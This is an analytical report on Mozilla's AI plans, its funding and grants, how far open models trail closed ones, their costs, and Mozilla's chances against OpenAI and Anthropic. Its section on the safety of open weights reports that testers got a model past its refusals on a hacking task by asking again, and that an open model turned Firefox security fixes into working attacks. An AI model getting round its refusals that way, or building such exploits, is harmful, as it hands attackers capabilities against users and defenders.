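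The growth in datasets is easier to confirm. At its November 2025 launch the platform had more than 300 datasets in 286 languages, and Common Voice could account for nearly all of them. Six months later the Foundation counted more than 600 datasets from over 190 organisations, including oral histories in Mada and newspapers in Romansh, a Swiss language. In September the platform offered 450 languages. Even if those included every Common Voice language, more than 150 came from other sources.

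### The incubator and the fellowships

The Mozilla Foundation started its incubator in November 2025 for projects that have a working prototype but no reliable income. It argues that funders pay for prototypes and young companies but neglect technology that communities already use and still need to develop. The first group of projects worked on access to data and transparency, in areas such as climate and AI accountability, according to the Foundation's *Good tech needs more runway* (2025).

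The second group is the Democracy x AI cohort, which covers the quality of information, openness in public institutions and participation in civic life. Mozilla Foundation (2025) set out the awards:

- Ten projects receive $50,000 each to develop and test their ideas, or $500,000 in total.
- Two finalists receive another $250,000 each, which brings the programme to $1 million.

More than 1,000 teams submitted proposals, according to Mozilla Foundation's *Democracy x AI Cohort*, so fewer than one in 100 could win a place. The first award would cover three months' pay for an engineer earning $200,000 a year, although it would last much longer in many countries. The projects also get a year of mentoring, according to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. Unlike companies backed by Mozilla Ventures, the winners don't have to give up shares, because the awards are grants.

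Fellowships support individuals. InfluenceWatch, a site that profiles nonprofits, reports that Mozilla has awarded $22 million since 2015 and has had more than 200 fellows, though these totals are several years old. Pindo's founder, Remy Muhire, was a Mozilla fellow. Mozilla also planned a Creative Futures Residency for 2026. It doesn't appear to have published a total budget for fellowships and residencies.

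Mozilla also has a research partnership with Mila, the AI institute in Montreal that Yoshua Bengio founded. The partnership isn't among the plans in Mozilla's January report, and Mozilla doesn't seem to have disclosed how much money, if any, it contributes.

### What the $125 million includes

Mozilla reports that it has put $125 million into philanthropic programmes since 2020. Its audited accounts show only $6.4 million for grants and fellowships in 2023 and $2.2 million in 2024. These figures can both be right because a charity's programmes include work by its own staff as well as money it gives away.

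| Item | Amount | Who gets the money |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropic programmes since 2020 | $125 million | Mozilla's own staff and projects, and outsiders |
| Grants and fellowships in 2023 | $6.4 million | Outside organisations and individuals |
| Grants and fellowships in 2024 | $2.2 million | Outside organisations and individuals |
| Data Collective | Up to $10 million | A Mozilla company |
| Democracy x AI cohort | $1 million over two years | Ten outside projects |

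If the $125 million covers 2020 to 2025, Mozilla spent about $21 million a year on average. Grants and fellowships averaged $4.3 million in 2023 and 2024, about a fifth of that. The rest presumably paid for campaigns, research, events, Common Voice and the people who ran them. In its tax return for 2024, for example, the Foundation attributed almost $11 million to advocacy for trustworthy AI, about five times the amount shown for grants and fellowships in the accounts.

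Grants and fellowships fell by two-thirds in 2024. Part of the fall may reflect timing, since accountants often record a multi-year grant in the year the charity promises it. The Mozilla Foundation was also changing its approach. In 2021 it gave much of its money to established nonprofits, including $375,000 to the New Venture Fund and $100,000 to the think tank New America, according to InfluenceWatch. By May 2025 the Foundation was redesigning its grants for technology projects.

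Mozilla hasn't published a total for its grants and fellowships in 2025 or 2026. The known awards to outsiders are modest. The Democracy x AI cohort costs about $500,000 a year, or 0.4% of Mozilla's $130 million AI budget for 2026. If all grants and fellowships returned to their 2023 level, they would equal about 5% of that budget. Payments to the Data Collective won't appear as grants in the group's accounts, because the money stays within the group until the Collective spends it.

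The Longterm Wiki also lists the Foundation as a founding member of Humanity AI, a coalition that plans to spend $500 million over five years. That total covers all members, so it is a poor guide to Mozilla's own giving.

### What the 2024 layoffs ended

In November 2024, six months after Syed took over, the Foundation laid off about 30% of its staff and closed its advocacy and global programmes divisions, according to the Longterm Wiki. Mozilla confirmed the cuts at the time, but said it was changing how it pursued advocacy rather than giving it up. In August 2026, Mozilla's home page still listed advocacy among the Foundation's activities.

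The closure fits the Foundation's later turn towards building things, but it may have weakened Mozilla's influence over the largest AI companies. Advocates can press for laws that OpenAI and Anthropic would have to obey, whereas the companies can ignore a dataset or a civic app. Other parts of Mozilla still do some policy work, including court briefs in the Google case and work with Columbia on the meaning of openness.

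### A check on the largest AI companies or a supplier to them

The Data Collective gives people the data itself, which OpenAI and Anthropic generally don't do. If OpenAI improved ChatGPT's Mada, speakers would get a better product for as long as OpenAI chose to offer it. With the association's recordings, a university in Cameroon could train its own small speech model and keep using it. Lelapa AI has shown with InkubaLM that a small team can build useful models for African languages.

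The largest companies want such data too. On 21 September 2026 the Gates Foundation announced a coalition of 60 organisations that aims, within five years, to make AI usable for 3.4 billion people whose languages it serves badly. Its announcement, *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026), lists the Data Collective, Lelapa, Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation, Google and Microsoft among the signatories. Elizabeth Kelly, who leads Anthropic's work on socially beneficial uses, told Pollard that the company's products "lag in many African languages". More data from the Data Collective could help Anthropic fix this.

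The coalition plans to offer shared data under open licences for every developer to use, and it promises to respect consent and data sovereignty. These aims can conflict, because a community that releases its recordings under a standard open licence can't stop Anthropic from using them. The Data Collective's custom licences allow such restrictions, but the coalition's members haven't yet decided how they will work together.

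Charging for data doesn't necessarily help smaller developers either. OpenAI could easily pay $10,500, but a startup in Yaoundé might not be able to. To favour local developers, the association would have to charge them less or restrict what large companies can do with the data.

Its bargaining power also depends on whether buyers can get similar data elsewhere. Dholuo, a Kenyan language, has one dataset under CC0 and another under a more protective African licence, so a company that dislikes the second licence can start with the first. Google is paying for a project to record more than 150,000 hours of speech across India, nearly four times as much as Common Voice had collected by December 2025. A community has more bargaining power when it holds the only good recordings of its language, but if it refuses to license them to the largest companies, its speakers may wait longer for an assistant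 that understands them.

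## Whether open models can match closed ones

Mozilla's plan assumes that open models are good enough to replace closed ones, or soon will be. By late 2026 the best open models were roughly three to seven months behind closed ones on most tests, which is close enough for a lot of everyday work, and they were usually much cheaper. But the gap is wider on tests whose questions developers can't see in advance, and most of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies that Mozilla doesn't fund.

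### What Mozilla reported

Mozilla published a report on open-source AI in July 2026 and revised it in September. The first edition drew on a survey of 1,494 developers and usage data from OpenRouter, according to Carey (2026), in *Mozilla Report*. The revised edition, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), bases its main comparison on the Intelligence Index, a score that the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from several tests. On 1 September, closed models held the top four places and open models the next four. The best open model, almost certainly Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot, was three points behind the leader.

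In July, Mozilla had put the gap at 3%. A three-point gap would equal 3% only if the leader scored 100, so the two figures aren't interchangeable.

The gap also depends on the task. K3 scored 88.3 on a test of work in a computer terminal, where OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8. K3 came first in a public vote on code for websites. On professional work such as reports and analysis, Claude Fable 5's Elo rating was 92 points higher than K3's, which means graders would prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time. Closed models were also much better with very long documents. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% at finding several facts in a million tokens of text, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model, scored 41%. Most of K3's results come from Moonshot or other companies that sell models.

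Mozilla also compared 16 notable open releases with the standard set by the Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that defines open source. None included the required "data recipe", the information about training data that would let others build a similar system. Mozilla prints the ten points of the Initiative's older software definition next to this result, which is confusing because the data requirement comes from a separate definition for AI. That definition was released in October 2024, according to the Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025*. The Allen Institute's OLMo and a Swiss public model show that full openness is possible, but the companies with the strongest open models don't practise it.

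Mozilla has an interest in the answer because it wants developers to choose open models, and Mozilla.ai sells tools for running them. Mozilla concludes from its survey that missing tools hold open models back more than a lack of ability does, an argument Mozilla.ai also uses to sell its products. The survey gives this some support. It found that 51% of developers had put an open model into production, against 63% for closed models, but only 17% complained that open models performed too poorly. The most common complaint, at 27%, was the cost of computing, which better tools can only partly reduce.

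In the report's defence, Mozilla lists the areas where closed models lead and takes most of its main figures from organisations that don't share its interest.

### What other testers found

Epoch AI's general measure is roughly in line with Mozilla's. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, and found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla, using the same index, found a gap of 5 points on 1 September.

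But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025. The lag therefore grew slightly during the period when, according to a Mozilla heading, open models "caught up".

Open models also tend to look better on public tests than on private ones. A developer can train a model on a public test's questions, deliberately or by accident, which raises the score without making the model more useful. *How far behind are open models?*, a May 2026 analysis by the people who run the WeirdML test, puts the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Some of that difference may come from faults in how companies host open models, which can make a model perform worse than it should.

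Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index in October so that private questions or answers decide 60% of the score. The gap between the best closed and open models widened from 3 points to 12. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, and Moonshot's new Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, but Moonshot hadn't yet released its weights. The best models that people could download, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, scored 32, according to 杨 (2026), in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, on the Chinese news site DoNews. That was four points below Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller Anthropic model.

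Private questions probably explain part of the change. The new index also gives more weight to long tasks for agents, so some of the wider gap may reflect a real weakness in open models that the old index mostly didn't measure. Not all the new tests favour closed models, though. One grades code by whether a project's maintainers would accept it, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28% on it, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 25.7%.

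The latest estimate is more favorable to open models. On 3 December, Raschka (2026) estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed models and that Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. Closed models have been improving quickly, so a lag of 93 days is compatible with a gap of 12 points.

| Source | Date | What it compares | Lag of open models |
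|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | May 2026 | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | May 2026 | Private tests | 8–10 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
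| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | About 3 months |

### Why a constant lag can mean a growing gap

Mozilla based its lag of 4.4 months on data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a human expert would need, that the model is predicted to complete half the time (METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). Time horizons have been growing exponentially, so a fixed delay produces a fixed ratio between closed and open models:

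closed horizon ÷ open horizon = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

With Mozilla's doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models, a 4.4-month lag means that closed models lead open ones by a factor of 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) = 1.74. When a closed model reaches 12 hours, as Claude Opus 4.6 did, an open model would reach 6.9 hours, about 5 hours less. Eleven months later, after two more doublings, closed models would reach 48 hours and open ones 27.6. The difference would have grown to about 20 hours, although the lag would still be 4.4 months.

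Closed models have probably been improving faster than Mozilla assumed. In January METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of about 131 days, or 4.3 months, for models released since 2023. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported about 3.6 months. At that speed, the same lag gives a ratio of 2.3:

| Closed model's horizon | Open model's horizon if horizons double every 5.5 months | Open model's horizon if they double every 3.6 months |
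|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 6.9 hours | 5.1 hours |
| 24 hours | 13.8 hours | 10.3 hours |
| 48 hours | 27.6 hours | 20.6 hours |

METR's estimate of how quickly AI time horizons double is fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis in several ways in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons could still be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

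Mozilla's estimate of the lag is less reliable. METR's list of updates up to May 2026 includes no open model after Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, so Mozilla seems to have had little data on recent ones. Its calculation also gives a doubling time of 3.9 months for open models and 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but a few models released in 2025 are weak evidence for that.

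Mozilla summarizes its result as "under eight hours either model does the job", and says that neither does past twelve. This summary is too simple, because a model fails half the tasks at its time horizon and some shorter ones too. It is also out of date, because by November Kinniment and colleagues had measured time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks.

The growing difference matters more to some customers than to others. The Irish bank's agent answers short questions about accounts, and those questions won't get longer as models improve. Once an open model answers them reliably, the bank gains little from a closed model that can work alone for two days. A software company that wants an agent to finish whole projects would lose more by waiting four months. So Mozilla can be right that open models suit most uses even if they never catch up.

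### What open models cost

Mozilla's case is stronger on price. Mozilla reports that the best open model costs 60% as much as the leading closed model and 30% as much as Fable 5. These are list prices per token, though, and a model that uses more tokens to finish a job can cost more than its price suggests.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the cost of finished tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from mid-2026, covers security tasks that both models in each pair solved every time:

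| Open model | Cost per task | Closed model of similar ability | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 | Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 |

The closed models were several months older, so newer ones may do the same tasks for less. Prices for open models can also rise. DeepSeek raised its output prices 2.3- to 4.6-fold on 16 August, which Mozilla calls the first list-price increase for an open model. Even if the whole cost of using DeepSeek rose 4.6-fold, each task would cost about $1.29, a tenth of the price with Opus 4.5. Other companies can also host DeepSeek's weights and charge less, which they can't do with Claude's.

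Few customers could run the best open models themselves. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At half a byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill 1,400 gigabytes of memory. Mozilla found that the best model that fits on one server scores ten points below the top of the index, and the best one for a single chip 23 points below. Most users of K3 will therefore rent it and depend on a hosting company's computers, though they can change hosts.

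Developers are using open models for serious work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that GLM-5.3 and K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that have driven Anthropic's growth, whereas hardly anyone used DeepSeek's famous R1 model for valuable work in 2025. In August 2026 DeepSeek overtook Google as the company with the most requests on OpenRouter. But OpenRouter attracts developers who shop around, and its figures leave out the many businesses that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

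### Who makes the best open models

Chinese companies make most of the top open models. In a mid-2026 ranking of AI companies by their best model, the newsletter Interconnects put Moonshot third, behind Anthropic and OpenAI. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, came fifth, ahead of Meta. Eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August were open-weight, and seven of the eight were Chinese.

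Mozilla has no known investment in any of the leading Chinese developers (Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba), and the model makers it has backed are much smaller.

The Chinese companies have done this with far less computing power than their American rivals. Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, close to the 150 of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released less than six months earlier. Training GPT-5 took about 11 times as much computing, by Epoch AI's rough estimates. This is encouraging for Mozilla because it suggests that a follower can copy much of the leader's progress with far less computing. But the same approach may not let a follower overtake the leader, and even a tenth of GPT-5's computing is more than Mozilla's allies are likely to afford.

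American companies release open models too, but they usually keep their best models closed. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120B two days before GPT-5 in August 2025, and it scored about 9 points lower on Epoch AI's index. If Raschka's figures are right, losing the Chinese models would nearly double the lag, from 93 days to Ergo's 177.

### If the releases stopped

Mozilla acknowledged in its 2025 strategy that its plan would be obsolete if big technology companies and China stopped releasing open models. Alibaba already offers some of its stronger models, including Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus, only through its own service. Moonshot presented K3 and K3.1 Pro before releasing their weights, so it could still have decided to withhold them.

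Money is one reason developers might stop releasing open models. In July Mozilla estimated that open models handled about a third of real-world AI use but earned only 4% of the revenue. Low prices help customers and hurt OpenAI and Anthropic, but they also leave open-model developers with less money to train their next models. A company that gave away its weights to attract attention may prefer to sell access once it has enough customers.

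Governments could also end the releases. K3 caused anxiety in Silicon Valley in July. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, writes in his introduction to the revised report that in the six weeks after the first edition, "Washington debated a ban and declined it". He adds that a major American lab had returned to open weights. He probably means Meta, which released an open-weight model on 10 August.

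An American ban could hurt Mozilla badly, even though it couldn't recall weights that people had already downloaded or bind a company in Beijing. A law against offering Chinese models would force Mozilla to remove Alibaba's Qwen from Firefox and take away the models that Mozilla.ai features in its Otari subscriptions. A law against releasing the weights of powerful models from the United States would leave Chinese developers with an even larger share of open models. The Chinese government could also restrict releases if it decided that the models were too valuable to share.

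People could keep using the existing models, so the bank's agent would go on working. But if closed models' time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months while open models did not improve, the ratio of their time horizons to those of open models would grow from 2.3 to more than 23 within a year. Fine-tuning could improve the old weights, though probably not enough to keep up.

### The safety dispute over open weights

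The main objection to releasing a powerful model's weights is that nobody can take them back. OpenAI can watch how people use its models, block suspicious requests, close accounts and withdraw a model that proves dangerous. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy the model and run it in private. Users can also undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, the model occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

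The best evidence is on cyberattacks. AISI tests models on 70 short security tasks, which range from ones a data analyst could manage to ones that need an expert. It also tests them on simulated company networks, including one whose 32-step attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier, and about as well on the networks as those released seven months earlier. In 2025 AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

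Other testers agree that open models are behind but getting more dangerous. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model at its release but was well below the best closed American models. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reached a similar result for its successor, GLM-5.3.

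Mozilla's browser, Firefox, is open source, so attackers can sometimes read a security fix and identify the vulnerability before users receive the update. In October Epoch AI reported an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. A closed model might manage this too, but its owner would have a chance to notice and stop it.

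According to AISI, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has encouraged organisations to invest in basic security and to use AI in their defences. That advice makes sense whichever kind of model an attacker uses, but it matters more when the model is open, because its developer can't cut off the attacker's access.

Supporters of open models reply that secrecy has its own dangers. Researchers need the weights for some safety work, as AISI itself points out, and hospitals or governments can run an open model without sending private data to its developer. Customers can also keep using a version that no company can alter or retire. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* lists being able to inspect and modify a system among the reasons to adopt open models. For Krikorian, the issue is "who has the power to shape, audit, and improve them". If only a few companies can do so,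 everyone else has to trust their judgement about what a model should do and whom it should serve.

The argument about power is stronger than the one about scrutiny. Thousands of people can run and adapt K3 without Moonshot's permission, which weakens Moonshot's control over it. Scrutiny is more limited, because none of the 16 releases Mozilla examined came with enough information about its training data. Outsiders can test these models and study their weights, but they can't check everything that went into them.

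Much of the dispute is about the strongest models. A small model that translates Swahili or summarises a web page is of little use to a hacker, and most of the models Mozilla's allies have made are like this. The objection is more serious for a model that can attack a company's network by itself. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. If open models followed at the past lag of four to seven months, defenders had until between August and November to prepare, though AISI warns that the lag may not hold for these jumps.

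Matching the big companies' abilities, as Mozilla aims to do, would shorten that time. If open models matched closed ones, attackers would get each new ability, without safeguards, as soon as defenders did. A lag of a few months does the Irish bank almost no harm, but it gives browser makers, including Mozilla, time to find and fix security holes first.

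## Whether Mozilla's money can change the market

Mozilla's $130 million AI budget for 2026 would pay for about a day of computing at either OpenAI or Anthropic. Mozilla accepts that it can't outspend them. Its hope of changing the market rests on the history of Firefox, and its argument has four premises:

1. A small organisation, Mozilla, helped to break Microsoft's hold on web browsers.
2. It did so by building an ecosystem of developers, volunteers and companies.
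3. AI is now at a similar stage to browsers 25 years ago.
4. A modest amount of well-placed money can therefore shift AI too.

The claim about Microsoft is mostly true, but the comparison with AI is much weaker, because a browser was cheap to make and cost almost nothing to supply to each additional user.

### How Microsoft lost the browser market

Mozilla says Microsoft controlled 95% of browsers about 25 years ago. Microsoft then let its browser stagnate, releasing Internet Explorer 6 in 2001 and version 7 only in 2006. In between, many users struggled with pop-up ads and security holes. Firefox 1.0, released in November 2004, blocked pop-ups and let people keep several pages open in tabs.

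Firefox's share of the browser market peaked at about 32% in late 2009, according to Statcounter. In September 2010, when Internet Explorer first fell below 50% worldwide, Firefox had 31.5%, more than all of Microsoft's other rivals combined. Google's Chrome had 11.5%.

The courts helped Mozilla, though it is hard to say how much. In 2001 a US appeals court upheld a finding that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, partly by shutting out Netscape's browser. A settlement the next year barred Microsoft from punishing computer makers that installed rival browsers. This probably did little for Firefox directly, because few computers came with it. But Microsoft knew regulators were watching, and it might otherwise have used Windows to obstruct Firefox or Google. The EU's main remedy, a screen that asked Windows users to choose a browser, arrived in March 2010, after Firefox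 had peaked.

Google's help is easier to measure. Google began paying Mozilla for searches in 2004, and Mozilla's revenue rose from about $6 million that year to about $53 million in 2005. Google also hired several of Firefox's main developers, some of whom went on to build Chrome.

Google's Chrome came out in 2008, overtook Firefox in late 2011 and passed Internet Explorer in May 2012. It has held roughly two-thirds of the browser market in recent years, while Statcounter put Firefox at 3.79% in May 2026. So Mozilla helped end Microsoft's dominance, but Google, a richer company with its own search engine and phone software, soon became dominant instead.

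The web was still better off than before. Google publishes most of Chrome's code, and Microsoft, Brave and others build their own browsers from it. But if AI followed the same course, OpenAI and Anthropic would lose their lead to another large company, and Google is again an obvious candidate.

### What the ecosystem did

Mozilla now credits its success to the ecosystem it built, not to having become "a significant player" among browsers. This explanation is odd, given that nearly a third of the market used Firefox, and it leaves out how the ecosystem grew.

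In 2003 many websites worked properly only in Internet Explorer. A bank had little reason to rewrite its site for the few customers who used something else. Once a tenth of its visitors, and later almost a third, used Firefox, the bank lost business if its site didn't work in that browser. Banks and other companies rewrote their pages to follow common standards, and the same pages then worked in Apple's Safari and eventually in Chrome. Developers outside the movement changed their habits because of Firefox's market share, though volunteers also mattered a great deal. They translated Firefox, wrote add-ons for it and helped pay for a two-page advertisement in the New York Times.

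Mozilla has no AI product that could exert similar pressure. Smart Window is still in beta, and Otari has few users. Most of the pressure on closed models comes from Chinese companies that release strong open ones. AI developers also already have something close to a common standard, because many suppliers accept requests in OpenAI's format. Mozilla therefore can't repeat the most valuable thing it did for the web.

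### What it cost to enter the market

Mozilla started cheaply. AOL gave the new Foundation $2 million in 2003, and Mozilla spent only about $8 million in 2005, its first full year with Firefox on the market. These sums leave out large contributions from Netscape, which had donated the original code, and AOL, which had paid many of the developers for years. Even so, a few dozen people with a good product could challenge Microsoft. Each new user cost them almost nothing and brought in money from searches.

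An AI company pays for computing every time someone uses its product. Mozilla acknowledged in its strategy that AI "introduces significant marginal costs per user". These costs make it harder to give a product away and earn money later.

The cost of competing with the leaders has also risen quickly. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified in May 2026 that the company's computing costs had grown from about $30 million in 2017 to tens of billions of dollars. He expected it to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Sina's *OpenAI总裁：今年预计在算力上花费500亿美元* (2026). Mozilla's present AI budget is about four times what OpenAI spent on computing in 2017.

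Microsoft had almost stopped improving its browser when Firefox appeared, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic release new models every few months. But AI is less concentrated than browsers were. Several leading companies compete, and open models are only a few months behind on most tests. Customers therefore have alternatives, which most people using the web in 2002 did not.

### Mozilla's AI budget in days of its rivals' spending

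When Mozilla announced its plan in January, OpenAI had raised more than $60 billion and Anthropic more than $30 billion, according to the CNBC report quoted by Slashdot. Both figures are now far out of date.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Capital raised | Over $180 billion | About $246 billion |
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $10 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating loss, same quarter | About $13.5 billion | $0.6 billion |
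| Computing costs | About $50 billion expected in 2026 | $9.9 billion in the quarter |
| Valuation | $1.25 trillion (sought) | $1.4 trillion |

Anthropic's figures are firmer because it had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives the quarterly results from Anthropic's amended securities filing of 2 November. *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (TMTPost, 2026) gives the computing costs. Anthropic had raised $141 billion before the sale (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). It then raised about $79 billion from the public and $26 billion from partners such as Google and Nvidia (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*).

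OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from press reports. Its revenue, loss and target valuation are from Dina (2026), *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*. The capital total is the sum OpenAI had raised by January plus a $122 billion round from March, mentioned in BriefTea's *OpenAI projects $278 billion in spending by 2030*.

Dividing Mozilla's money by a rival's daily computing costs shows how long it would last:

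days = Mozilla's money ÷ (rival's computing costs ÷ days in the period)

OpenAI's $50 billion a year is about $137 million a day. Anthropic's $9.9 billion over 92 days is about $108 million a day.

| Mozilla's money | Days of OpenAI's computing | Days of Anthropic's computing |
|---|---|---|
| AI budget for 2026 ($130 million) | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Whole budget for 2026 ($650 million) | 4.7 | 6.0 |
| All reserves ($1.4 billion) | 10.2 | 13.0 |

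Computing is only part of what these companies spend. Anthropic's total operating expenses were $17.5 billion in the quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), a rate that would use up Mozilla's AI budget in about 16 hours.

The gap between Mozilla's spending and that of Anthropic and OpenAI will probably widen. Anthropic has signed contracts worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. According to Stan (2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*), OpenAI told a business partner in July that it expected to spend about $856 billion on computing and infrastructure between 2026 and 2030.

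These comparisons exaggerate Mozilla's disadvantage in one respect. Much of the computing is used to answer questions from paying customers, so its cost is closer to an expense of making each sale than to an investment in better models. Mozilla doesn't have to cover that expense for the developers it helps.

Spending this much also makes the leaders vulnerable. OpenAI is on course to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). Anthropic is in better shape, but Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, found that the company can't cancel about 70% of the $630 billion of infrastructure deals listed in its first filing, so it will owe that money even if customers leave.

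Lower prices on new models and customer discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, nearly five times Mozilla's yearly AI budget. Nolan suggests that competitors' price cuts may be responsible. Cheap open models are probably part of that competition, though how large a part is unclear.

Mozilla could therefore have an effect out of proportion to its budget if its tools made customers more willing to switch. Anthropic's revenue is running at about $68 billion a year, and losing 0.2% of it would cost Anthropic more than Mozilla spends on AI. But a loss that small would barely affect Anthropic, whose revenue grew by $5.4 billion in the last quarter.

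### What the critics say

Many Slashdot readers reacted badly to the announcement. One thought it could be the end of Mozilla, and others asked why it was putting money into AI while neglecting its browser. Another reader pointed out that Mozilla had not committed all its reserves to AI, so some of this anger was misplaced. The criticisms that still apply are that Mozilla has too little money, spreads it too thinly and has a poor record with new products.

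Mozilla has to divide $130 million among AI products, developer tools, startups, data and grants, while Adaption, one small company in its portfolio, raised $50 million in a single round. A critic could reasonably argue that Mozilla would achieve more by picking one or two of these activities and funding them properly. Spreading the money protects Mozilla from a single bad choice, but it also makes it less likely that any project will grow large enough to affect the market.

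Slashdot readers also brought up Firefox OS, a phone operating system that Mozilla launched in 2013 and abandoned within about three years. Mozilla later bought Pocket, an app for saving articles, and Fakespot, which looked for fake product reviews, and closed both in 2025.

Mozilla's strategy document is nearly as harsh. Mozilla acknowledged its mixed record, then added "Slow." Its list of threats includes competitors that move faster. Mozilla also admitted that its experiments with products that might replace the browser were limited and that "we don't have an overall theory of action" for them.

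Mozilla wrote this in June 2025 and has since released Smart Window and Otari and opened the Data Collective. It is moving faster than before, but Otari arrived three years after Mozilla.ai began. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in one year, so a delay of even a few months is a serious setback for anyone who wants to compete with it.

### What a small sum can do

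Mozilla replies that it doesn't need to train a leading model or match anyone's spending. According to Jungco, Mark Surman told CNBC that the alternative to the big companies is "a lot of small pieces that add up". He expects this to take years, with members of the alliance looking for gaps the leaders have left in the market.

Some of Mozilla's past projects support his view. Mozilla helped found Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit service that has given websites free security certificates since 2015. A site needs a certificate to encrypt its visitors' connections, and many owners had gone without one because certificates cost money and were awkward to install. Let's Encrypt ran on a few million dollars a year. About 40% of the pages that Firefox users loaded were encrypted in late 2015, and more than 80% were by the end of 2020. Google deserves some of the credit, because Chrome began to warn people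 about unencrypted sites.

Mozilla also paid for much of the early work on the programming language Rust, which Microsoft, Google and Amazon now use. It earned very little from Rust, and in 2020 it laid off many of the people who worked on it.

Both projects removed an obstacle that was cheap to fix and that almost everyone faced. AI has similar obstacles, such as the lack of recordings in smaller languages and of good tools for agents that run on open models. Computing power is different because each new user adds to the amount needed.

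Allies can also add money. Seven of the fund's open-model and infrastructure companies together raised about $387 million in the major rounds for which figures are available, three times Mozilla's yearly AI budget. Mozilla can't take much credit, since most of these companies would have found investors without it. The total would pay for less than four days of Anthropic's computing. In January, Mozilla Ventures was exploring whether to raise more capital, according to the CNBC report, but it doesn't appear to have announced any.

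The Allen Institute, which is outside Mozilla's portfolio, is a better example. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised it $152 million over five years to build fully open models for science. That is about $30 million a year, less than a quarter of Mozilla's AI budget. So Mozilla could afford to support serious research on open models, but not to develop models that would beat the leading ones.

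### Surman's appeal to middle powers

Governments are among the few possible allies with enough money to narrow the gap. In June, Surman (2026) called in *Mozilla President* for a coalition of "middle powers" to develop open-source AI together. These are countries such as Canada, Japan and the members of the EU, which have money and expertise but depend heavily on American or Chinese technology.

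His argument starts with the control that open models give countries over the technology they use. The US government had recently suspended access to Mythos, Anthropic's most powerful model, which showed other countries that Washington could cut them off. No government can withdraw an open model once people have downloaded it. A country could run such a model on its own computers, adapt it to its own languages and share the cost of development with others. Mozilla similarly argues in its strategy that governments should pool resources, including computing power.

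Surman names several governments that have moved in this direction:

- Canada gave priority to open-source AI in its national strategy.
- The EU promised to support open-source alternatives at every level of AI, back startups and write purchasing rules that favour open source.
- The UK announced an Open Source Builder's Fund to attract talent.
- Germany and Japan were looking at ways to include open source in their plans.

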